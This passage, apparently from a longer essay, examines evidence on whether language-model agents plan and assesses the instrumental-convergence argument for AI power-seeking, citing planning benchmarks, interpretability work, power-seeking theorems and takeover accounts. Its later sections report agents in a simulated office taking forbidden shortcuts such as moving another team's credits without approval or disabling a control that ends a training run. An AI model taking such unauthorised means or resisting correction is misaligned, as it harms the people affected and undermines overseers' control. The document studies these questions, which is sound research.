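In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes what language models do as approximate retrieval, in which a model rebuilds likely text word by word from patterns in its training data. He thinks models don't choose combinations based on the results they would produce. A model can therefore write a new plan without working out whether it would succeed.

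On Kambhampati's account, language models recombine learned routines all the time, but their plans fail because nothing ensures that the steps work together. He distinguishes knowing the steps from assembling them into a plan in which they don't interfere with each other, and he counts only the assembly as planning. Planning theory needs nearly the same condition to distinguish D's search from a hen's running about.

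His group tested the claim with Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a hand moves one block at a time to build given stacks. GPT-4 solved about 30 per cent of the problems. When the group renamed the actions and objects, GPT-4's score fell sharply, while ordinary planning programs solved the renamed problems without difficulty.

The group's benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), replaces the names with misleading words or random strings. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists some of the misleading words, such as "attack" for picking up a block, "overcome" for stacking, and "craves" for one block sitting on another. A model trained on planning problems, but never on the renamed version, produced no valid plans for it. It tended to ignore the new description and write the ordinary Blocksworld actions.

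Renaming changes how a problem looks but not what each action does. This is the reverse of Cook and Fowler's two-box test, in which the boxes looked equally worth pushing but only one was useful. Agent C would fail after renaming because its cues would be gone. Agent D would find the same plan as before because it works from a list of what each action does.

Scores have changed a great deal since then. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds and used a program to check every plan. The table shows how many problems each system solved with the normal names and with those names replaced by random strings.

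| System | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best ordinary planning program | 234 | 234 |

Stronger models lose less from renaming. Familiarity doesn't seem to explain much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure alone, but it lost seven problems on those four kinds and seven on the four it never recognised.

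Weaker models still depend on familiar wording. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the terms in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, which had to reply with only the plan, solved 67.5 per cent with the original terms and 40 per cent with all of them renamed. *EvoPlan* (2026), whose tests used Qwen3-32B, reports 0 per cent on both kinds of renamed Blocksworld for methods in which a language model writes the plan directly. Approximate retrieval may still describe such models fairly, but it no longer fits the strongest ones, at least if it means retrieving plans through familiar wording.

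One objection to renaming the actions in a planning problem is that it tests symbol manipulation and not planning in natural language. For this reason, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives objects random names but keeps the names of actions. The objection is a fair reason to discount a failure, since a person would also make more mistakes if "feast" meant taking a block off a stack. But it is no reason to discount a pass, because a model that solves the renamed problems must have used the problem's description of each action.

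A model may still be able to pass by following a learned recipe, without searching through alternatives. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, found that Gemini 3 Pro could write the shortest possible plan for Blocksworld problems with more than 100 target blocks. It also did well when they disguised the towers as an abstract graph, though failures began at around 90 targets.

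In these problems, the shortest plan is to move every block that covers a target onto the table and then stack the targets. This requires no comparisons. Each covering block takes two actions, and so does each target after the first, so two targets under a total of four blocks take 2 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 10 actions. Corrêa and colleagues saw Gemini use a cruder version, putting every block on the table and then building the goal from scratch.

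Bohnet and colleagues then put two targets in each tower, so the simple recipe worked less well. The model still solved about 58 per cent of the problems but found the shortest plan for only 10 per cent, down from 21 per cent. Its valid plans were about 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary. The 21 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that the model's successful plans for the ordinary problems are always the shortest.

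The model's written reasoning suggests that it works through the moves one at a time. Bohnet and colleagues leave open whether it also has an internal map of the towers. Either way, it seems to have a good method for one type of problem and a worse one to fall back on. That goes well beyond retrieving plans, but the model may still be recombining methods.

### Looking ahead inside a network

Some researchers have looked inside networks for signs that a later step influences the present one, then changed the networks' activity to check that the signs matter.

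In an early study of chess, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network in the program Leela Chess Zero. The full program searches through possible moves, but they used only the network, which suggests a move without explicit search. On difficult puzzles, they altered the network's activity one square of the board at a time. Altering it at the square the player would move to on the following turn had an unusually large effect on the choice of the present move. In positions with one clearly best line, a probe predicted that later move with 92 per cent accuracy.

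This is stronger evidence than the probe alone, because a network could represent a later move without using it. Here, changing the activity on the later square changed the network's current output.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained by a model-free method to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. For each square, probes of the agent's internal activity predicted whether it would step there, and whether and in which direction it would push a box from there. Together these predictions formed a route, which the agent had often worked out before it moved. When the researchers added the pattern for a different route to this activity, the agent usually took that route, even if it was longer.

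In some of the examples, the agent began to form a route that couldn't work and replaced it before acting. This is very close to adaptive replanning, though the agent detected the block through computation inside its network.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a similar Sokoban network builds its routes. Small learned components extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The strength of activity along each path helps decide which branch survives. So the network looks ahead by running learned parts repeatedly in new arrangements.

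Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activity represented possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted one for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". The model apparently picked an ending and then wrote towards it, but this doesn't show that it compared different ways of getting there.

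These results count against inferring how an agent chooses from how it learned. Daw and colleagues' habit system stores one value for each action, but a network that learns from rewards without a model can come to do much more than that. The Sokoban agent acted on a route that its network had computed, as the belief criterion for goal-directed action seems to require. Nobody has run the corresponding test for the desire criterion, for instance by making one of the targets worthless just before the agent moves.

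Planning theorists can accept these results, since they already hold that planners assemble learned parts. The results also fit the idea that flexibility comes in degrees, because a network may look only two moves ahead. A behaviourist could call the Sokoban route one of Epstein's covert chains, but the agent is also planning, because it acts on where the chain ends. The results do show that an agent made entirely of learned parts need not work like C.

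These results are weaker evidence about language-model agents that meet a blocked route. Chess and Sokoban networks train on one game for a very long time, and looking ahead helps in nearly every position. The rhyme example covers a single line of verse, and Arghal and colleagues could predict only a few of their model's next moves from its activity. A coding agent might look ahead on the kinds of route it met often in training and react to cues everywhere else, and we could not tell from one successful detour which it had done.

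## How much flexibility the argument for consequentialist pursuit needs

People who worry about advanced AI often treat an agent's detours as evidence of what it is after. Their argument has three steps:

1. The agent reaches the same outcome when something blocks its usual route.
2. It therefore selects its actions by whether they lead to that outcome.
3. It will therefore also select means that nobody wants it to use, such as gathering resources or resisting correction, when those serve the outcome.

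The third step relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things help bring about almost any outcome. An agent can't finish a job after someone has switched it off, and most jobs go better with more money or computing power. If the argument is right, an agent could do harm in the course of an ordinary job, even if no one gave it a harmful goal.

Agents B, C and D all got a usable library when the server was down, so all three satisfy the first step in that case. To see how they would differ on the other two steps, suppose a colleague keeps a copy of the library in a private folder. Each agent is able to open the folder but doesn't have permission to.

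### Why persistence looks like pursuit

Some defenders of the argument make the second step almost by definition, because they use "wanting" in a behaviourist sense: an agent wants an outcome if it keeps bringing it about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. They leave open whether anything inside the agent resembles human desire. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, so an agent that can overcome two kinds of obstacle wants its outcome slightly, and the more kinds it can overcome, the more it wants it.

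Proponents of the argument expect developers to build agents that want things a lot, because developers would like to hand over long jobs. A long job brings surprises that nobody could list beforehand, and an agent that got diverted by each one would never finish. Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose a job brings 100 obstacles, and failing to get past any one of them ends the job. An agent that gets past 95 per cent of obstacles finishes with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent. An agent that gets past 99 per cent finishes about 37 per cent of the time.

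Real jobs are easier than this, since obstacles repeat and an agent can often go back or ask for help. Still, the calculation makes it hard to believe that a fixed list like B's would be enough. It doesn't rule out an agent like C with a very large repertoire.

On this view, a person who tries to correct the agent is one more obstacle. An agent that has learned to get past broken compilers and missing files might get past the person in the same way. The outcome it pursues may also differ from the one the developers had in mind. Evolution, for example, favoured people who left more descendants, but people want good food and company, and many use contraception.

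A different defence starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The program upgrades to a membership with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by accepting a deal that allows evening visits only. The user now pays $6 for less than the first membership offered. Each choice looked good by itself, but the strengths of the program's preferences changed from one choice to the next. Coherence arguments use cases like this to support the conclusion that an agent does best by putting consistent values on outcomes and maximising the expected total.

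The researcher Rohin Shah objected that this rules out no behaviour, since even a creature that only twitches on the ground is perfectly consistent if it values exactly that series of twitches. Grace replies that the creature probably doesn't value that. If its actual preferences conflict, it or its makers have a reason to change it, however consistent it looks from outside, and it may lose out to more consistent competitors. She expects most such changes to make an agent pursue ordinary outcomes more forcefully, because it stops working against itself.

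Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and she points out that humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of it. She also accepts that the arguments may not apply to something without preferences, which seems to describe C. The pressure on C would have to come from outside. For example, a user who keeps waiting for builds of libraries that nobody needs has a reason to replace C with D.

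Carlsmith (2025) names three prerequisites in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, and they go beyond persistence: the AI can plan strategically, its motivations extend over long periods, and its incentives make seeking power the most rational choice. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* divides the first into a capability and its use. The AI must be able to search over plans, choose between them by some criterion and carry them out, and its behaviour in a particular case must also come from that process. Having the capability doesn't guarantee its use. For example, D could be able to compare routes and still install libraries on most days without comparing any. An experiment that shows an agent planning in one job therefore doesn't establish that it plans in the next.

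### What each degree of flexibility gives the argument

In the second step, "selects" can refer to selection by training or by the agent. Training selected C's build routine because building folders had brought rewards, so C came to do it more. But when the folder appears on the screen, C doesn't choose a build for its result. The first step gives good evidence of selection by training, since routines that reliably reach an outcome rarely arise by accident. The third step needs selection by the agent, because it predicts that the agent will use means that training didn't specifically reward.

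The table shows what four degrees of flexibility would mean for the private folder.

| How the agent gets past a block | When it opens the private folder | After someone locks the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fallbacks, like B | When its list includes looking in other people's folders | It goes on to the next item |
| Recombination triggered by cues, like C | When the folder turns up in a search, even if the copy inside is useless | It does whatever the new error message triggers |
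| Recombination selected by result in a familiar domain, like D | When it expects the copy to work, has no better route and has no other reason to hold back | It looks for another combination of its software routines |
| Search for new means across domains | The same | It looks for any way round the lock, such as talking the colleague into opening it |

All four kinds of agent could satisfy the first step, if the obstacles suit them. Only D and the agent that searches across domains satisfy the second. D selects by result, but from a limited set of routines, which limits the unwanted means it can find.

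The third step makes two claims. The first is that the agent will sometimes use means that nobody wants. All four agents might do that, and C is in one way the worst, since it opens the folder even when doing so is pointless. The second is that the agent will use unwanted means *because* they serve the outcome, so that closing off one leads it to look for another. To do this, the agent must select means by their results, and to find means that nobody thought to close off, it must also search across domains.

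Search isn't sufficient either. An agent can see that opening the folder would work and still leave it shut because it gives more weight to its colleague's privacy. Critics of the argument focus on this difference between finding a plan that works and choosing it.

### Planning that stays within one kind of work

In an unfinished online dialogue, Gillen and mattmacdermott discuss the difference between D and the agent that searches across domains. They consider an AI that can carry out a six-month machine learning research project, which requires setting objectives, breaking them into parts, and revising plans when they fail. They disagree about whether such an AI would also try to take over other people's machines if it ran short of computing power.

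mattmacdermott thinks it might well not. An AI that learned from human researchers could combine their tactics in new ways without ever considering a tactic from outside that set. It wouldn't think of taking over a machine and then reject the idea because of a rule. Its learned habits would add up to consequentialist behaviour within research and might not do so anywhere else. In the same way, one system could choose chess moves by looking ahead and choose jokes by repeating ones it had come across. It could even know how to take over a machine without this knowledge ever entering its planning, because how much a system knows and how much of that it plans with are separate matters.

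Gillen accepts that such a system is possible but doubts that research training would produce it. Researchers often find that they lack something and then work out where to get it. An AI that does research well must have learned this pattern from thousands of varied examples, so it should apply it to computing power as well. He claims that any genuinely new six-month project has more than ten parts that differ further from the AI's training than getting more computing power does. If the AI can cope with those, it would be odd for it to fail at getting more computing power.

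mattmacdermott admits to having no refutation of this, but doubts that patterns learned in training are as general as Gillen supposes. Some language models can name an actor's mother, but can't name the actor when given the mother's name. A model like that would plan well for some problems and badly for others that need the same fact. Gillen replies that a particular fact may be hard to retrieve, but the habit of looking for missing facts doesn't depend on the subject.

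mattmacdermott and Gillen also consider an AI that developers have trained to favour one scientist's style of research. mattmacdermott expects this training to narrow the range of ideas the AI considers without changing its goal. Gillen expects a good researcher to notice eventually that it never has certain kinds of idea, and to try to have them. If so, a limit on what an agent considers would weaken as the agent got better at its work, unless the limit were part of its goal.

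How much flexibility the argument needs seems to be the crux, and there is little evidence on it. The mixed results on whether trained models can join skills they practised separately give mattmacdermott some support, but those models were small, and neither side of the dialogue is talking about small models. Gillen's claim about the ten parts is more useful to test because it predicts that agents that handle new obstacles within their own work should do about equally well when getting past an obstacle requires going outside that work.

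### One goal for each job, or one goal throughout

An agent might search very widely for ways to achieve an outcome and still pursue a different outcome in every job. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* uses this possibility to challenge two well-known accounts of how AI might seize power. In one, the AI behaves well during training only to protect a long-term goal of its own. In the other, it learns to want reward and takes over to get more of it.

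The essay separates behavioural flexibility from what it calls consequentialist planning. A system is behaviourally flexible if it gets past obstacles to whatever it is directed towards. Consequentialist planning also requires the system to have preferences about outcomes that stay much the same across tasks and extend beyond the current one, and to produce its outputs because they best satisfy those preferences.

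The essay's example of a system with goals is a rat that has learned to press a lever three steps away. If the experimenter moves the rat back to six steps, it walks all six, so we predict it better by saying that it goes to the lever than by saying that it takes three steps. This standard is too weak for the argument's second step, because a rat that walks towards a lever it can see and presses it on arrival would behave the same way without expecting anything. But most developers want agents that are flexible in this sense, and *Two Tales* accepts that future AI will be.

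The gap between flexibility and consequentialist planning is easy to state with logical symbols. Let $e$ be a job and $O$ an outcome. Evidence that an agent gets past obstacles in every job supports

$$\forall e \; \exists O : \text{the agent pursues } O \text{ in } e$$

which means that for every job there is some outcome the agent pursues in it. The two takeover accounts need

$$\exists O \; \forall e : \text{the agent pursues } O \text{ in } e$$

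which means that there is a single outcome the agent pursues in every job. The first doesn't imply the second. A coding agent may pursue a working library this morning and a reproducible crash this afternoon, and it may not care about either tomorrow.

This is a sound objection to the two accounts, but it does less damage to the three-step argument. An agent that pursues a working library for only one morning still has a reason to open the private folder that morning. One reader of *Two Tales* replied that one copy of an AI with a harmful goal in one job might be enough, since an AI that can break into computers can make its job last as long as it likes. That reply assumes a very capable agent, but it shows that a limited goal doesn't guarantee limited harm.

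The essay's other distinction, between what is useful for one of an agent's goals and what is best in light of everything it values, also applies to agents with short-lived goals. A sprinter who wants to win has some incentive to poison the other runners, but she usually wouldn't, even if she could get away with it. Instrumental convergence in the weak sense is only the claim that power and resources would help with many goals. To predict that an agent will pursue them, we also have to know what else it cares about, and we can learn little about that from its success at detours.

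### What the theorems assume

Several researchers have tried to prove that capable agents tend to seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the proofs fall well short of the conclusion people draw from them. He separates the claim that power would help many agents reach their goals from the claim that many agents will pursue power, and both from the strongest claim, that many will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

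One of the best-known theorems, from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, shows that actions that keep more options open are best under most arrangements of rewards among states. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state permanently, or enter a room with three other states and stay in any of them. If the four states have different rewards, there are 24 ways to order them, and shutting down has the highest reward in only 6. An agent patient enough to care only about where it ends up will avoid shutdown in the other 18. The theorem also covers much more complicated environments.

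Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states he calls Dreamland, where the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 30 states and the room still has three, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 10 of every 11 orders. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go there. If we accept this result, we have an easy way to make agents harmless. If we find it absurd because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are alike, we have to look at what the agent values, and counting states is no longer enough to show that it would avoid shutdown.

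Thorstad also objects that rewards aren't randomly ordered. Designers choose them, and training shapes what an agent learns from them. There are many more ways to mistreat an old lady than to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to mistreat her. He makes a similar point about a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. The agent strips any region where it would lose less than it would gain elsewhere. Whether it strips the region with humans depends on how much weight it gives that region, and the model includes no reason why designers would make that weight low.

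These objections seem strong against the claim about humanity losing control. The three-step argument needs much less than that claim does, since an agent that opens a private folder to finish a job has already used an unwanted means. Thorstad also relies on agents having other values that hold them back, as people do. He cites evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, but a system that shares our judgements might not act on them. He says that someone could argue this, but asks them to do so instead of assuming it.

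Both models also describe agents that take the best course available. They assume the highest degree of flexibility, so they can't show that an agent has reached it, and they don't apply to B or C. Turner and a co-author speculate that training a capable agent would give it internal goals that lead it to seek power, but as Thorstad notes, their proofs don't establish this.

### Whether the difference matters for predicting harm

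On most obstacles, an agent that responds to cues with routines from a large repertoire will act the same as an agent that searches for a route by weighing results. Routines become familiar because they usually work, so a familiar cue usually points to a route that leads to the goal. If testers watch an agent get past 200 obstacles of this sort, they can't tell which kind of agent it is, because both kinds would pass all 200.

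A single test in which the cue points the wrong way can provide stronger evidence. Suppose an agent that weighs results avoids the useless route 95 per cent of the time and a cue-driven one avoids it 10 per cent of the time. If the testers thought the two equally likely beforehand, one pass should make them about 90 per cent confident that the agent weighs results. The pigeons with two boxes faced this kind of test, but most studies of agents with failing tools have used obstacles where cue and result agree.

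Some people think this distinction doesn't matter for predicting harm. If an agent resists correction in nearly every situation it meets, the people it resists have the same problem whatever the cause. Human history partly supports this view. Humans came to dominate the planet without anyone planning it over centuries. Many individuals wanted slightly better tools or a little more land, and evolution had already given them a taste for influence. Agents can gain a great deal of power by acting often enough on habits and drives that work well enough.

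The cause of an agent's behavior matters for predicting what harm it will do in situations where nobody has yet watched it. If the agent, like C, runs learned routines in response to cues, testers can find the harmful routines by presenting the cues, and training can probably remove them one at a time. Such an agent will also do harm that no one would predict from its goal, because it runs damaging routines even when it gains nothing from them. If the agent instead searches for new ways to reach its goal, removing the harmful routines that testers have found may only lead it to use one they haven't found.

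Gillen takes a position between these. He calls a process consequentialist if it copes with obstacles the agent has never met, whatever the process is made of. But he adds that an observer can't establish this from the behaviour alone. The observer has to know enough of the agent's history to be sure it isn't repeating something it learned, and has to see it overcome many different obstacles. That seems right, but this standard is hard to meet for a language model, since few people outside the developer know what the model was trained on.

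### Agents offered a forbidden shortcut

The most direct evidence on the third step comes from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tested ten models on seven office-like tasks in a simulated computer system. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is short of cloud credits, and the agent can either scale down the team's services and ask for an extension or move credits from another team without the required approval. In others, the shortcut is to submit a job under an account that isn't the agent's own, override a maintenance control, or disable the control that is about to end a training run.

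Nobody suggested the shortcut to the agents, who had to find it in the files and tools on the system. After each run, a program checked the state of the system to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut and, separately, whether it had completed the task. Each model tried every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The table shows how many of the 210 runs under each condition included the shortcut. Some counts are calculated from the differences and totals that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

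| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Policy on the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Success described as critical | 4 |
| Success critical, with a threat to survival as well | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden but useful, official route blocked | 37 |

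Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs overall, or 5.1 per cent. Eighteen of these were in the two conditions that permitted it, so the rate does not measure disobedience alone. When the shortcut was forbidden and the official route was open, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, about 2 per cent. Blocking the official route raised this to nearly 18 per cent.

A blocked route therefore did push agents towards means nobody wanted, as the third step predicts. But in 173 of the 210 blocked runs, the agents didn't take the shortcut, and most left the task unfinished. Faced with the same shortage of 500 credits, GLM-5.1 took them from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and stopped. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. Those last two models finish office tasks of this kind without trouble, so a model's ability to reach outcomes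 didn't determine whether it would use forbidden means to reach them.

The drop from 17 runs to 1 when the shortcut became useless is the best sign that agents chose it for its result. Permission was the same in both conditions, and only usefulness changed. This resembles tests in which rats stop pressing a lever that no longer makes a difference. The parallel may not be exact, because if making the shortcut useless also removed the warnings about a shortage, an agent that moves credits whenever it sees a warning would have stopped too.

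Raising the stakes had no effect, which is odd if the agents were weighing the gain from finishing against the harm of breaking a rule. They should then have broken the rule more often when finishing mattered more. Perhaps they treated the rule as fixed, or perhaps they didn't take the stated stakes seriously. With only 4 cases in the baseline, a modest effect in either direction would also be hard to see.

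Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of all 86 cases and judged that in 83 the agent had used the shortcut in order to complete the task. In 74 of those, it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy, or another document stating the limit, before it acted. These findings rule out some innocent explanations, but agent B would also try the official route first if the shortcut came later on its list.

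A smaller follow-up tested how persistently the Gemini models took the shortcut. With the official route blocked, they took it in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy, stating the limit in the instructions, and giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck each reduced this to 4 of 18. An agent determined to complete the task would have little use for a way to report failure, because a report doesn't complete the task. So in many of these cases, the agents probably weren't determined to complete it and may have lacked an acceptable way to stop. The sample is small, and in most of the remaining cases a tool for moving credits was readily available.

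None of this required much flexibility. The shortcut was always a short step from the tools the agent was already using, so an agent like D, or possibly C, could have found it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues saw no evidence of coherent planning against the users' wishes and accept that their tasks are short and simplified. The experiment shows that the third step sometimes holds within a familiar domain, but not whether agents would look for unwanted means outside it, because the tasks never required them to.

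If rewarding results led models towards unwanted means, the effect should show up during training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tests for this effect in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. In the last stage, the model is rewarded only for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. At each stage, the researchers gave it the same 76 prompts about topics such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and hiding bad behaviour. A judge model marked whether each answer showed power-seeking or deceptive reasoning.

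The share of such answers was 25 per cent before the reward-based stages, 38 per cent after a stage that trained the model on preferences between answers, 46 per cent early in the final stage and 12 per cent by the end. The peak probably matters less than it looks, since the rise from 38 to 46 per cent is only six more prompts out of 76. A second judge also agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of answers at the peak, little better than guessing. The fall is better supported, because the judges agreed on 88 per cent of the final answers and a larger version of the model also started at 36 per cent and ended at 22.

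So training on checkable results doesn't seem to have made this model talk more about seeking power. But the model only wrote answers and couldn't act on them, and acquiring resources rarely helps to solve maths problems. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may narrow a model's behaviour around the reasoning that earns rewards. A model trained on long jobs in which extra resources help might develop differently.

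Neither experiment put a real organisation at risk. If agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the computers of a company that had no part in the test, even one such case would show that agents can use unauthorised means against a real organisation, and it would make the low rates in simulated offices less reassuring.

A single case wouldn't show how often agents act this way, though, or how they came to choose what they did. In a hacking test, breaking into computers is the familiar routine and the test itself cues it, so agents that search for whatever works and agents that do what they have practised could both break in. To tell them apart, investigators would have to rerun the agents in a version of the test where breaking in is useless.
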